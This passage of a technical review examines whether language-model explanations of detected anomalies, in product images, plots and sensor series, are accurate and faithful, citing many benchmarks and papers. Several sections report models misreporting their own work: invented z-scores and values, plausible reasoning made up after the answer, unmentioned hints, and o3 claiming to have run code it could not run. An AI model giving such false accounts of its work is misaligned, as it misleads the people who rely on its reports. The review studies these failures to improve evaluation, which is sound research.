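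Part of this stability comes from the judges calling more ties. Without labels, they called a tie in 82% to 94% of comparisons under the evidence-first method and never under the ordinary prompt. A tie is usually the right answer for summaries this similar. However, a judge that always answered "tie" would look perfectly stable, so the method also needs testing on pairs that differ in quality.

A judge of anomaly explanations could likewise copy out the relevant readings before grading. For the ten sensor readings, it would write that position 6 is 20, position 7 is 35 and position 8 is 21, then compare these values with the explanation's 18 and 24. A simple program could check the copied values against the series and discard any grade based on a misreading.

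## Explanations of images and plots

An explanation of a photograph usually contains few numbers, and most of its checkable claims are about whether there is a fault, what kind it is and where it is. A model can correctly report that a product is defective but call a crack a stain, place the crack on the wrong side or describe damage that isn't there. On a line plot, it can identify the anomalous stretch but call a dip a spike.

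*IAD-R1* (2025), a paper on training small models to inspect products, shows several models' answers about one defective zipper. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported a defect and described a dark circular stain on the fabric to the left of the zipper. The paper's own model also reported a defect, but described a missing part in the middle. Although both verdicts were right, at least one of these explanations was wrong unless the zipper had two defects. DeepSeek-R1 works only with text, and its answer refers to "the detailed description of the image you provided", so it may not have received the picture.

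Newer models can also report a different type of defect from the one in the label. *M3-AD* (2026) gives an example of a textured surface labelled as contaminated. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both correctly reported a defect, but compared it to a scratch or a crack. This is a milder error, since a streak of dirt can look like a scratch and neither model presented its description as certain. It could still matter in a factory, where someone can wipe off dirt but may have to scrap a cracked part.

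### Turning an explanation into questions

Studies of industrial inspection often grade written explanations with a single number. *GenAU* (2026), for example, measures detection, location and defect type separately, but uses one "GPT-Score" for the reasoning. *AnomalyJev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead checks the claims in an explanation against what is known about the defect. Its images come with the true defect type and a mask marking the defective area.

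The method has three steps:

1. A small language model with 0.8 billion parameters answers 15 fixed questions about the explanation. One asks whether the text claims a defect, one asks which type it names, and nine ask whether it places the defect in each region of a 3 × 3 grid. Another asks whether it gives a position at all. The other three ask whether the claimed anomaly is physical damage or a broken rule (such as a missing part), whether the text agrees with the model's stated verdict, and whether it cites a concrete visual feature.
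2. The small model chooses from listed options and writes no text. It doesn't see the image, because its task is only to determine what the explanation claims.
3. A fixed rule compares the claimed defect, type and regions with the truth.

The score excludes the questions about agreement with the verdict, the kind of anomaly, and visual features. An explanation that contradicts its own verdict therefore loses points only if the contradiction changes the answer to a scored question.

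The rule produces two scores. Wang and colleagues call the first "faithfulness", although it measures what this report calls accuracy. A right verdict scores 1 with no wrong details, 0.5 with one and 0.25 with two. The second score, completeness, is higher when an explanation names the right type and place of the anomaly. Human experts rated the same two qualities on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 3. Under their instructions, answers about a hazelnut with a crack at the upper left would get the following ratings.

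| Answer | Accuracy, 1–5 | Completeness, 1–3 |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, a crack at the upper left." | 5 | 3 |
| "Yes, there is a defect." | 5 | 1 |
| "Yes, a cut at the upper left." | 3 | 2 |
| "Yes, a crack at the lower right." | 3 | 2 |
| "Yes, a cut at the lower right." | 2 | 1 |
| "No, the hazelnut is intact." | 1 | 1 |

The second row shows why the method needs both scores: accuracy alone would favour vague answers, as a count of faulty explanations does.

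Wang and colleagues collected 11,586 explanations from 11 models. Five of the models were built for anomaly detection: AnomalyGPT, AnomalyR1 and three versions of AnomalyThink. The other six were Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemma 3 12B, InternVL3 8B, LLaVA-OneVision 7B, Qwen2.5-VL 3B and Qwen3.5 9B. The specialised models had slightly higher average scores, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

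### Agreement with the experts

Two experts rated 440 explanations for accuracy without knowing which model had written them, and gave identical ratings in 91.6% of cases. Both experts co-wrote the paper, so outsiders using the same instructions might agree less often.

Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the explanations in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. AnomalyJev reached 0.940, and Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge reached 0.970. The best open judge, Qwen3-VL-30B, reached 0.946 when it received the truth in words, but only 0.864 without it. AnomalyJev is about 150 times cheaper to run than the Gemini judge.

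The overall correlation makes AnomalyJev look better at checking details than it is, because half of the 440 explanations are for products with no defect. When a verdict of "no defect" is correct, the explanation has no defect type or location to get wrong, so the rating depends only on the verdict.

| Judge | Physical damage (154 explanations) | Missing or misplaced parts, wrong quantities (66) | No defect (220) |
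|---|---|---|---|
| AnomalyJev | 0.715 | 0.845 | 0.995 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.842 | 0.877 | 0.988 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.839 | 0.874 | 0.995 |

A version of AnomalyJev that checked only the verdict reached 0.871 on all 440 explanations. Adding the defect type raised this to 0.939, and then adding the place raised it only to 0.940. The place mattered much more for completeness, where the correlation rose from 0.751 with the verdict and type to 0.877 with all the claims.

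### Right verdicts with wrong details

Wang and colleagues do not report how often a right verdict came with the wrong defect type or location. The experts also rated 220 of the explanations for completeness. Of these, 175 were for defective products, and 165 of those had the right verdict. Some of the 165 mixed correct and incorrect details, but Wang and colleagues do not report how many.

Average accuracy ratings don't show how often correct verdicts come with wrong details, because they also include wrong verdicts, which always get a 1. Suppose two models each inspect 100 defective products. The first recognises 50 of the defects and describes them all perfectly, so half of its answers get a 5 and half get a 1. The second recognises all 100 but names the wrong type of defect every time, so all its answers get a 3. Both models average 3, even though all of the second model's correct verdicts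 come with a wrong detail and none of the first's do.

To separate the two, researchers would first have to select the defective products that the model judged correctly. They could then count how many of those explanations gave the wrong type of defect, the wrong location, both, another invented detail or no checkable detail, and report the accuracy of the verdicts separately. Wang and colleagues could do this without collecting new ratings, because the experts already recorded which parts of each answer were wrong. A fair comparison between models would also have to use the same products, because a model that detects only obvious defects has easier ones to explain.

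*M3-AD* reports separate scores for the verdict, defect type and location. GPT-5.1-mini gave the correct verdict for 65.7% of images, but its F1 was only 0.498 for type and 0.141 for location. Missed defects also lower these F1 scores, so they don't show how often the type or location was wrong when the verdict was correct. However, during training, the paper's own model earned points for type and location only after it had correctly reported an anomaly. The same condition could be used when reporting results.

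### How close a location has to be

The share of locations judged wrong depends heavily on the scoring rule. When Wang and colleagues' experts rated accuracy, they accepted any overlap between the stated region and the mask. *M3-AD* asks models for a rectangle around the defect, divides the area shared by the true and predicted rectangles by the total area they cover, and requires a result of at least 0.3. If the true rectangle is 10 pixels square and lies entirely inside a predicted rectangle 20 pixels square, the result is 100/400 = 0.25, which fails this test but would pass the experts' test. For the paper's 4-billion-parameter model on surface textures, the F1 for location falls from 0.856 with a threshold of 0.1 to 0.577 with a threshold of 0.5.

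A loose rule also makes lucky guesses more likely. Lee (2026), in *Deciding Without Pointing*, applied AnomalyJev's nine-region grid to product photographs from MVTec AD, one of the datasets Wang and colleagues used. Among images whose defects covered fewer than seven regions, always answering "centre" would be right for 60.3%. A correct location is therefore weak evidence that a model saw the defect, especially if the answer is "centre".

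Even a precise location does not show that the verdict depended on what was there. Testing that requires changing the image. Lee did this with Clef-flash, which answers questions about images with probabilities instead of text. Replacing all the defective patches with matching patches from a normal product reversed 76.2% of the correct detections, while replacing the same number of other patches reversed 3.4%. This is good evidence that the verdicts on these images depended on the defective areas, although the inserted patches may have introduced unnatural edges or patterns.

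Lee also examined the model's internal attention, which people often read as a map of the image areas a model used. One such map matched the defect masks well but barely correlated with how much each patch affected the verdict. One could test whether a written explanation is faithful by replacing the area it names and asking the model for a new verdict.

### What a fixed list of questions misses

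Checking claims separately identifies the mistake, which an overall rating does not, and it can also be more reliable. When Wang and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for one overall score instead of giving them detailed criteria, the models' correlation with the experts fell by about 0.06 for accuracy and 0.07 for completeness. Both models then did worse than AnomalyJev, even though they had the mask and the true defect type.

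AnomalyJev can't penalise a false detail that none of its questions covers. If a model correctly reported a crack at the upper left but invented rust around it, the rust would not affect the score. AnomalyGPT's explanations often included a count of defects, such as "there are 2 anomalies", which AnomalyJev did not check. On the expert-rated explanations, AnomalyJev ranked AnomalyGPT second of the 11 models for accuracy, while both experts ranked it fifth.

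Some positions are also hard to express on a grid. An explanation may place a defect "near the teeth" of a zipper, and checking this requires knowing where the teeth are. Such descriptions were more common for VisA, a dataset that Wang and colleagues kept out of training. On VisA, AnomalyJev's correlation with an expert was 0.871, compared with about 0.93 for the two commercial judges. Without the place check, AnomalyJev's correlation was 0.893, so the check did not help, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

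The small model can also find claims that are not in an explanation. An early version found a defect type in every answer of the form "Yes, there is a defect in this product", because every training explanation that reported a defect also named its type. After Wang and colleagues added training examples without details, the model handled 83% of these vague answers correctly. The remaining errors could make an accurate but vague explanation look fabricated.

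### Training a model to explain plots

A marked interval is the time-series equivalent of a mask. *Tiny but Trusted* uses such intervals to train VisAnomReasoner, a model that receives a line plot and returns the anomalous interval with numbered reasoning steps. Four larger models received the true interval for each of the 2,576 training series and wrote candidate explanations. A scoring rule then selected one explanation per series, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the selected explanations.

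The scoring rule gave weights of 0.3 each to the accuracy of the interval, references to visible patterns, and clarity. It gave only 0.1 to consistency with the plot's axes, the part that penalises invented times and values. An explanation with entirely unsupported numbers could therefore beat one with accurate numbers if its clarity score was more than a third of a point higher on a scale of 0 to 1. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, was given the plot and scored the text.

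Giving a model the correct label helps it explain the right anomaly, but the explanation may not resemble an honest account of finding it. *MMR-AD* (2026), which covers product images, gave Qwen2.5-VL-72B the location and type of each defect and told it not to reveal the hint. The paper accepted an explanation if the location it gave matched the true one, a test the model could pass by copying the hint. A model trained on such explanations may learn to present a guess as the result of an inspection.

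Training on explanations improved VisAnomReasoner's detection. The 7-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 0.74, compared with 0.62 for the same base model trained only on intervals. This improvement does not show that its explanations are faithful, since the reasoning steps come after the interval in the training examples printed in the paper.

### The blind comparison

The ratings for unsupported claims given earlier come from a blind comparison, in which they were one of four qualities rated. For each of the 25 plots, the six volunteer annotators received one explanation from the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B and one from VisAnomReasoner, in random order and without the models' names. They saw the true interval shaded in red and the predicted one in blue, and rated each quality from 1 to 5, where 5 was best.

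| Quality | Original model | VisAnomReasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Claims are visible in the plot | 2.27 | 3.94 |
| Describes the right type, such as a spike, drop or shift | 2.03 | 3.75 |
| Avoids unsupported patterns, values, times and causes | 1.91 | 3.84 |
| Gives enough detail to support the decision | 1.75 | 3.85 |

Not everyone rated every item, but in 112 cases the same person rated both explanations of a plot. VisAnomReasoner had the higher average in 104 cases and the lower average in 4, with 4 ties. Its mean advantage was 1.85 points (95% confidence interval 1.66 to 2.05). That interval is probably too narrow if it treats the 112 comparisons as independent, because they cover only 25 plots. If all the ratings of a plot counted as one observation, the interval would be roughly 1.4 to 2.3, which would still indicate a large improvement.

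It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the explanations themselves. On the full test set of 740 series, the original model predicted 1,784 false intervals and found 517 real anomalies, while VisAnomReasoner predicted 223 false intervals and found 576. An explanation of an anomaly that isn't there will almost inevitably contain unsupported claims. The volunteers could also see when an interval was wrong, which may have lowered their ratings for all four qualities. As with AnomalyJev, comparing only the plots on which both models found the right interval would help separate the effect of better explanations from that of better detection.

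GPT-4o also compared the two models' explanations on all 740 test series and chose VisAnomReasoner's in 69.6% of cases, a much smaller majority than among the volunteers. GPT-4o received the plot and the two explanations but not the true interval, so it may have chosen convincing descriptions of the wrong event. The volunteers judged only a small sample, however, which could have contained easier cases.

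### Numbers that a plot does not show

The test series contain 6,259 values on average. On a plot 1,000 pixels wide, about six values would share each column of pixels, so neither a person nor a model could read the values next to a given point. VisAnomReasoner can apparently find anomalies without this detail, since shrinking the plots to 500 pixels wide only lowered its F1 from 0.739 to 0.736. A correct interval is therefore no evidence that the model could read the exact values it quotes.

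The instructions for the training explanations allowed numerical estimates only from the labels and marks on the axes. A model can reasonably estimate from a plot that a line rises to about 0.25, but not that the value is 0.2473. A z-score is even harder to obtain because the model can estimate the mean and standard deviation from a plot only roughly at best. A z-score given to two decimal places is therefore probably invented, unless the model also had the data or the plot displayed the z-score.

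The volunteers had the same limitation, since they rated the explanations against the plots. A program with the original series could check more, including whether the values in the interval are above or below the usual level. For example, a model might see a plot of the ten sensor readings and correctly flag position 7 but describe it as a dip. The program would find that the value there is 35, above the median of 20, so the anomaly is a spike.

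## Why the verdict can be right when the reasons are wrong

Flagging an anomaly often takes less information than describing it. In the series of ten sensor readings, a model can flag the 35 by detecting only that one number is much larger than the rest. Quoting the neighbours requires finding two particular entries in the list, giving the index requires counting, and giving a z-score requires arithmetic on all ten values. An error in any of these steps would make the explanation wrong but leave the verdict right.

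Finding a spike can take much less precision than quoting the values around it. Suppose a model reads each value with a random error that has a standard deviation of 2. The chance that the second-highest reading, 22, would look higher than the spike of 35 is about two in a million. But any one reading has only about a 20% chance of rounding to the correct whole number, so the model would get 35 and both its neighbours right less than 1% of the time. Real models may not misread numbers in this way, but other kinds of imprecise reading can also be accurate enough to find a spike and too inaccurate to quote from.

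A model can sometimes give the right verdict without seeing the data. One type of question in ARFBench asks whether a series contains an anomaly. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5 a description of each series but no plot, it answered 82.9% of these questions correctly, compared with 82.0% with the plots. Most of the series contain an anomaly, so always answering yes would score 84.7%. But on questions about an anomaly's timing, size, type or affected channel, removing the plots lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 55.9% to 21.6%, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

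### Tokens, positions and sums

In a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Zhou and Yu tested several explanations for how models detect anomalies. They generated 400 series of 1,000 values for each of four kinds of anomaly: bursts of noise in a regular wave, values far out of range, changes of trend and changes of frequency. They then asked four models from 2024 to return the anomalous intervals. The main score, affinity F1, gives partial credit for an interval near the real one. Qwen-VL-Chat never scored above 0.13 when given the series as text, so the text comparisons below cover only Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and the 76-billion-parameter InternVL2.

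One possible source of error is that models read text as tokens, and a single token may contain several digits. To separate the digits, Zhou and Yu put spaces between them, so that 0.246 became "2 4 6". This raised GPT-4o-mini's score for changes of trend from 0.12 to 0.26 but cut its other three scores by almost half. Zhou and Yu suspect that the longer input and unfamiliar format hurt more than the spacing helped. Tokenization may still cause the model to misread some digits, even though spacing them out did not help overall.

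Long lists are a clearer problem. Zhou and Yu shortened each series from 1,000 values to 300 by interpolation, and although this discards information, the score rose in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and anomaly type. Shortening also makes explanations harder to check. Position 100 in the short list corresponds to about position 331 in the original, and its value may be a blend of two original values. If a model quoted positions and values accurately from the short list, they could look invented when checked against the original.

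Counting is hard for a model because it receives numbers as tokens, and some numbers can take up more tokens than others. The 300th number could be the 900th token or the 1,200th. A miscount of two positions barely affects a verdict that covers a long interval, but it changes both of the neighbouring values that an explanation quotes.

A model doesn't have to count when it reads a plot, but it can still find an anomaly without marking exactly where it begins and ends. With plots of the noise bursts, Gemini found 91% of the anomalous points on average, but only about half of the points it flagged were anomalous. Its affinity F1 was 0.94, while its ordinary F1, which gives no credit for near misses, was 0.61.

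Arithmetic over a whole series is harder still. A z-score for one of n values takes 4n + 2 operations. The mean takes n − 1 additions and a division, the standard deviation takes n subtractions, n squarings, n − 1 additions, a division and a square root, and the z-score itself takes one more division. That is 42 operations for ten readings and 4,322 for the 1,080 values in each segment that Dong and colleagues gave to GPT-4. If a model got each operation right 99.9% of the time, it would complete all 42 without a mistake 96% of the time and all 4,322 about 1% of the time. Many small mistakes would hardly affect the result, but a model limited to a short answer can't write out thousands of steps.

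A model can also produce a z-score without calculating anything. Language models learn which text is likely to come next, and texts about outliers often say that a value "exceeds 3 standard deviations". Once a model has called a point an outlier, this phrase is a likely continuation, whatever the point's actual z-score. The invented z-score and ARIMA claims that Cherkaoui collected look like this kind of error. Better arithmetic would not prevent it, because the model does not attempt the calculation.

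### Step-by-step prompts

Zhou and Yu found no evidence that asking for written reasoning improved detection, which it should have done if the mistakes came from answering too quickly. They write that performance "steadily drops across all models and anomaly types", but their detailed results are more mixed. The table below shows affinity F1 averaged over the four kinds of anomaly, using text shortened to 300 values.

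| Model | No example, direct answer | No example, step by step | One example, direct answer | One example with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| InternVL2 76B | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

Adding "Let's think step by step" without an example lowered the score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and anomaly type. Including reasoning in a worked example raised the score in 7 of the 12. So the drop seems to come from asking for reasoning without showing what to reason about.

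The worked reasoning may instead have helped by telling the model what normal data looked like, such as a regular wave between −1 and 1, which the model had to infer from the plain example. The printed example also gives the anomalous interval before describing what happened there, so if a model followed this format, its description could not have affected the interval it chose.

This helps to reconcile Zhou and Yu's result with LLMAD. Liu and colleagues report that their three-step prompt improved detection, but LLMAD also supplies definitions, rules and similar stretches of past data. Dong and colleagues likewise found GPT-4 competitive with conventional methods only after adding examples and step-by-step prompting. The studies used different models and datasets, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause, but their results are consistent with the view that guidance about the data helps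 and a bare request to reason does not.

### Teaching a model to add wrongly

Zhou and Yu also tested whether detection depends on arithmetic. Before the anomaly task, they showed the models a conversation about adding 678,678 and 123,123, in which the assistant says that mathematicians have proved carrying wrong. The assistant then adds each column without carrying and gets 791,791 instead of 801,801. A control conversation taught the ordinary method.

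The false lesson cut Gemini's accuracy on 100 five-digit additions from 100% to 12%, but Gemini still answered every logic test question correctly. Between 4% and 9% of random five-digit sums need no carrying, depending on how one treats the first digit. An accuracy of 12% therefore suggests that Gemini followed the false rule almost every time and may not have lost any ability to add.

Detection scores from text differed by at most 0.04 between the false lesson and the correct one in each of the 12 combinations. Zhou and Yu conclude that the models' understanding of time series is unrelated to their ability to calculate.

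That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The experiment tested whether models use addition to follow trends, but the text scores for changes of trend were only 0.06, 0.05 and 0.14 after the correct lesson, so they had little room to fall. When given plots, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.575 on trends after either lesson. It would get the same score by never reporting an anomaly, because exactly 57.5% of those series contain none.

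Some other scores for plots changed a great deal. InternVL2's score for out-of-range values fell from 0.75 after the correct lesson to 0.34 after the false one, while Qwen's score for frequency changes, with one example, rose from 0.03 to 0.39. Learning to add wrongly should not help a model see a change in frequency, so the prompts must have affected these models in ways that had little to do with arithmetic.

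A model that writes out sums by a false rule will get most means and z-scores wrong, yet these models detected anomalies in text about as well as before. This is what we would expect if the verdict does not depend on the sums that an explanation would need, though Zhou and Yu scored only the intervals and so did not test this directly.

### Supplying positions and removing the pattern

If counting is part of the problem, a prompt can include explicit indices so that the model doesn't have to count. In *Delving into Large Language Models for Effective Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (NeurIPS 2025), Park, Jung and colleagues combined such prompts with statistical decomposition, which splits a series into parts such as a trend, a repeating cycle and a remainder.

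A series such as 10, 20, 10, 20, 10, 10, 10, 20 is missing a peak at its sixth value. Subtracting the usual alternation of 10 and 20 leaves 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −10, 0, 0. The sixth value is now the only one that isn't zero, so a model no longer has to work out the cycle to find the missing peak.

The combined method beat 21 existing ways of prompting on Zhou and Yu's benchmark, with a relative improvement in F1 of up to 66.6%. For example, a rise from 0.30 to 0.50 would be about that large.

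The gain supports the view that models lose track of where things are, but the 66.6% is for both changes together, so it doesn't show how much the indices contributed. Indices alone gave mixed results in Zhou and Yu's experiments. Compared with a plain list of the same 300 values, a format with an index and a value on each line lowered affinity F1 in 10 of 12 combinations, while ordinary F1 rose in about half of them. Printing the indices saves a model from counting, but it lengthens the input, and the model still has to pick out the right line.

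Better detection does not guarantee better reasons. With the decomposed series, a model could truthfully cite the remainder of −10, or it could find the right index and invent the neighbouring values. The explicit indices make invented values easier to catch.

### Misperceptions in real incidents

Xie and colleagues had models explain their ARFBench answers, then sorted a sample of 50 errors from all the models by cause.

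| Cause | Share of the 50 errors |
|---|---|
| Misperceiving the series | 48% |
| Ignoring part of the information, or lacking knowledge of the field | 42% |
| Not following the instructions | 10% |

The 24 errors in the first group include invented values, invented time ranges, wrongly chosen intervals, and reasoning from other false details, so fewer than 24 are invented values.

All 50 answers in the sample were wrong, so the 48% doesn't measure how often fabrication accompanies a correct verdict. A sample of wrong answers can't include the errors that matter most here, in which a model misquotes a neighbour and still answers correctly.

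Elsewhere in the paper, a model that combines a forecasting model with a vision-language model was asked whether anomalies in two series were correlated. It correctly answered that both series had anomalies but that they were unrelated. Two human experts had each given a different wrong answer. The model's explanation cited the anomalies' different dates and shapes, and added precise times for a surge that began "around 19:59". Xie and colleagues comment that the model invented some details but reasoned correctly. The verdict depended only on the dates, so the false details did not affect it.

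This model's training may have encouraged such details. Another model wrote the reasoning in the training examples after seeing the correct answers. In the last stage of training, the model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so inventing a time did not lower its reward as long as the answer was right.

### What models report about their own working

The clearest case of a correct answer with an unfaithful explanation comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study that traced which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku influenced its output. The model added 36 and 59 by one method but, when asked, described the method taught in school. As *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises, the researchers also found cases where the model made up plausible reasoning to support an answer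 it had been given. This was visible in the trace of the computation but not in the model's text.

Prompts that ask a language model to explain anomalies often list the anomalous values. Because the model is given the anomalies, its explanation cannot be an account of how it found them.

Other models also add by methods that aren't taught in school. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a spiral that climbs as the number grows and whose angle repeats in cycles. The models add by combining these positions. Take 36 + 59 in a simplified version with a cycle of ten, where each unit is worth 36°. The last digits, 6 and 9, are at 216° and 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5, the last digit of the sum.

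A model asked how it added two numbers will probably describe carrying the 1 instead of what it actually did, because that is how people write about addition. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in the opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no access to a record of how it reached that answer. It can therefore claim to have used a textbook method, just as it can attribute an outlier to a z-score it may not have calculated.

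Models can misreport actions as well as calculations. Transluce, an AI research organisation, reported in 2025 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code when it had no means of running any. This is similar to citing a statistical test that nobody ran. The o3 claim is easier to check than a claim about mental arithmetic, because an operator knows which tools the model had.

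More capable models don't necessarily make fewer false claims. In its system card for o3, OpenAI found that o3 made more accurate claims and more inaccurate claims than the earlier o1 when answering questions about people. Similarly, a model that makes more claims when explaining anomalies could give more correct numbers and more invented ones.

### How far stated reasoning reflects the cause of an answer

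Researchers have tested this more widely on reasoning tasks outside anomaly detection. In one common design, the prompt contains a hint about the answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should mention the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time.

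This rate may not measure unfaithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes later work suggesting that a model may leave out an influential hint because its reasoning is incomplete. This objection is weaker for fabricated explanations of anomalies, because brevity could explain why a model omits a neighbouring value but can't explain why it cites one that isn't in the data.

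A correct answer is also little evidence of faithful reasoning. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link, across datasets and models, between how faithful the reasoning was and whether the answer was correct. The paper's measure of unfaithfulness for the final answer did rise with the model's uncertainty about that answer, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. If the same holds for anomaly detection, a checker with limited time should start with the explanations for the verdicts the model was least sure of, even when those verdicts are correct.

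Written reasoning seems to matter more when a task is hard. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, and that models often keep writing long after they have settled on one. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes similar results, in which heavier computation and training for reasoning both strengthened the link between the written steps and the answer.

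A model may not need written reasoning to detect an obvious spike, so its explanation may have little to do with the verdict. A subtle change in variability may require the model to work through the data in writing, so the explanation is more likely to reflect how it reached the verdict. In TSQueryBench, spikes were the easiest anomalies to describe correctly and changes in variability were the hardest. The explanations with the most accurate numbers could therefore be among the least faithful to how the model reached its verdict.

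Looking inside the model offers a more direct test. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified internal concepts that a model used both in its written reasoning and when answering directly, then removed them and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. The size of the effect varied with layer depth, and measures of overlap alone did not capture it. A model could likewise have "neighbouring value" active internally while writing about neighbours, without that concept affecting its verdict.

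### Changing the cited values

Suppose again that a model correctly flags the 35 and writes that its neighbours are 18 and 24, when they are 20 and 21. The model may have flagged 35 because it was the highest number and made up the comparison afterwards, or it may have compared 35 with its real neighbours and misquoted them. Both would produce the same text, so telling them apart requires changing the data.

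*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts a statement in the reasoning as irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test that instead changes the factors in the input that the model called decisive, then checks whether the model behaves as its reasoning implies. The second test also works when the reason comes after the verdict, because the model answers the altered question from the beginning.

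| Change to the ten readings | If the model flagged the highest number and explained it later | If the model compared 35 with its neighbours and misquoted them |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbours become 25 and 26 | The quoted neighbours stay near 18 and 24, or vary without a pattern | The quoted neighbours rise by about 5 |
| The neighbours become 33 and 34 | The model still flags only position 7 | The model stops singling out position 7 |
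| The 35 becomes 21 | The verdict disappears | The verdict disappears |

The last change is a useful check on both accounts, though it cannot distinguish between them. If the model still flagged position 7, the value there did not cause the verdict. The model might have copied the position from an example in the prompt.

The first change tests the explanation and the second tests the verdict, so their results can differ. A model might correctly report that the neighbours of position 7 had risen, but flag position 7 only because it held the highest number. Its explanation would then be based on the data but would not give the reason for the verdict.

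Herrewijnen and colleagues raise several objections to such tests. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, it may react to trivial changes such as a missing comma, and it may answer from general knowledge without using the input. Altered inputs can also look unnatural. This last problem is smaller for a list of readings than for a sentence with words removed, since 25 is as natural a reading as 20. To address the other problems, the tester needs to repeat the runs and, as a control, make equal changes to readings that the explanation didn't mention.

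For example, suppose changing the cited neighbours changes the verdict in 30 of 100 runs, and changing two other readings changes it in 10 of 100. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 11, so the neighbours probably had some influence. A single run of each version would provide almost no evidence either way.

The closest equivalent among the anomaly studies is Lee's experiment on product photographs. Lee replaced the defective patches, and most of the verdicts reversed. The experiment tested only the verdicts, because the model gave probabilities and no written reasons.

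Without such tests on time series, the kind of error gives some evidence of how it arose. If a model cites a statistical test or z-score that it had no means of calculating, it probably made up the claim to fit the verdict. An index that is off by one, or a wrong time attached to a correct comparison of dates, looks more like a misreport of something the model did take from the data. One explanation can contain both kinds of error. If a model writes that the spike at position 8 reaches 35 and has a z-score of 4.6, it may have read the value correctly but miscounted its position, then added a z-score because explanations of outliers usually include one.

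## Explanations built on computed statistics

A program can calculate the exact z-score of the 35 among the ten sensor readings, so a system doesn't have to rely on a language model for it. Developers have used such programs to compute statistics for the model to quote, to run a detection rule that the model wrote, and to produce examples of reasoning for the model to learn from.

### Giving the model the statistics

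Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues at Hitachi tested the simplest version in *Exploring LLM-Based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (2025). They simulated ten days of hourly data from an air-conditioning system with nine sensors and three kinds of fault: refrigerant leaks, compressor faults and blocked filters. For each hour, a model had to decide whether the latest readings were anomalous compared with the previous day or two, and explain its answer. It received the raw readings, eight statistics for each sensor (minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, median, two quartiles and trend), or both. For a 36-hour window, the statistics reduce 324 readings to 72 figures.

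The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. The ranges cover prompts with and without data from normal operation, because including that data made no consistent difference.

| Input | Precision (share of alarms that were right) | Recall (share of anomalies found) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics only | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Statistics and raw readings | 0.72–0.73 | 0.88–0.95 | 0.79–0.83 |
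| Raw readings only | 0.72–0.75 | 0.84–0.93 | 0.79–0.81 |
| Simple statistical rule, no language model | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that summarising the readings helps detection, but the evidence for this is weak. The simple rule found every anomaly, with precision and overall accuracy both at 0.73. It must therefore have flagged nearly every hour, and about 73% of the hours must have been anomalous. A detector that flagged every hour would have an F1 of about 0.84, the same as GPT-4.1-nano with statistics. With raw readings, GPT-4.1-nano flagged fewer hours, with about the same precision. The larger GPT-4o also scored 0.84. When a model flags nearly every hour, a correct label is little evidence that its explanation is sound.

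Lee and colleagues reproduce a language model's explanation that accompanied a correct alarm. The model cited a rise in the outdoor temperature to 21.98 °C, a rise in the indoor temperature, a spike in compressor power and a low airflow of 200. These figures may all be correct, but the outdoor rise is not evidence of a fault, because the outdoor temperature in the simulation follows a daily cycle that none of the faults affects. The model also described the airflow as typical of a system that is off or barely running, then counted it as a sign of abnormal behaviour.

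In a false alarm, the model wrote that airflow had spiked to 1000, "well above" both the 75th percentile of 319.44 and the previous maximum of 1000. The model cited the correct maximum, but the spike only equalled it. Lee and colleagues describe a tendency towards "statistical over-reliance", in which the model flags extreme values even when an engineer would expect them, such as high airflow on a hot day. They present these explanations as anecdotes and don't count the errors. In a separate experiment, they showed models their past verdicts with the correct labels, and most of the models became less accurate.

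A model that is given statistics doesn't have to do the arithmetic, so it has less need to invent a z-score. It can still miscopy a figure or attach it to the wrong sensor. A program could prevent this by filling in the numbers, with the model writing only a placeholder such as "previous maximum airflow". The program could also check comparisons and reject a claim that 1000 is above 1000. Neither step would stop the model from citing an outdoor temperature that is irrelevant to the anomaly.

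### Sensor changes in oil wells

In *An Explainable LLM Agent Layer for Open-World Anomaly Detection in Oil Wells*, Lopes, Vieira and colleagues (2026) went further and withheld the raw series altogether. Their agent comments on the output of an existing detection system. It uses a large open model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which receives 13 measurements for each of four pressure and temperature sensors, along with profiles of known faults. One measurement is a z-score:

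z = |ē − b̄|/σ,

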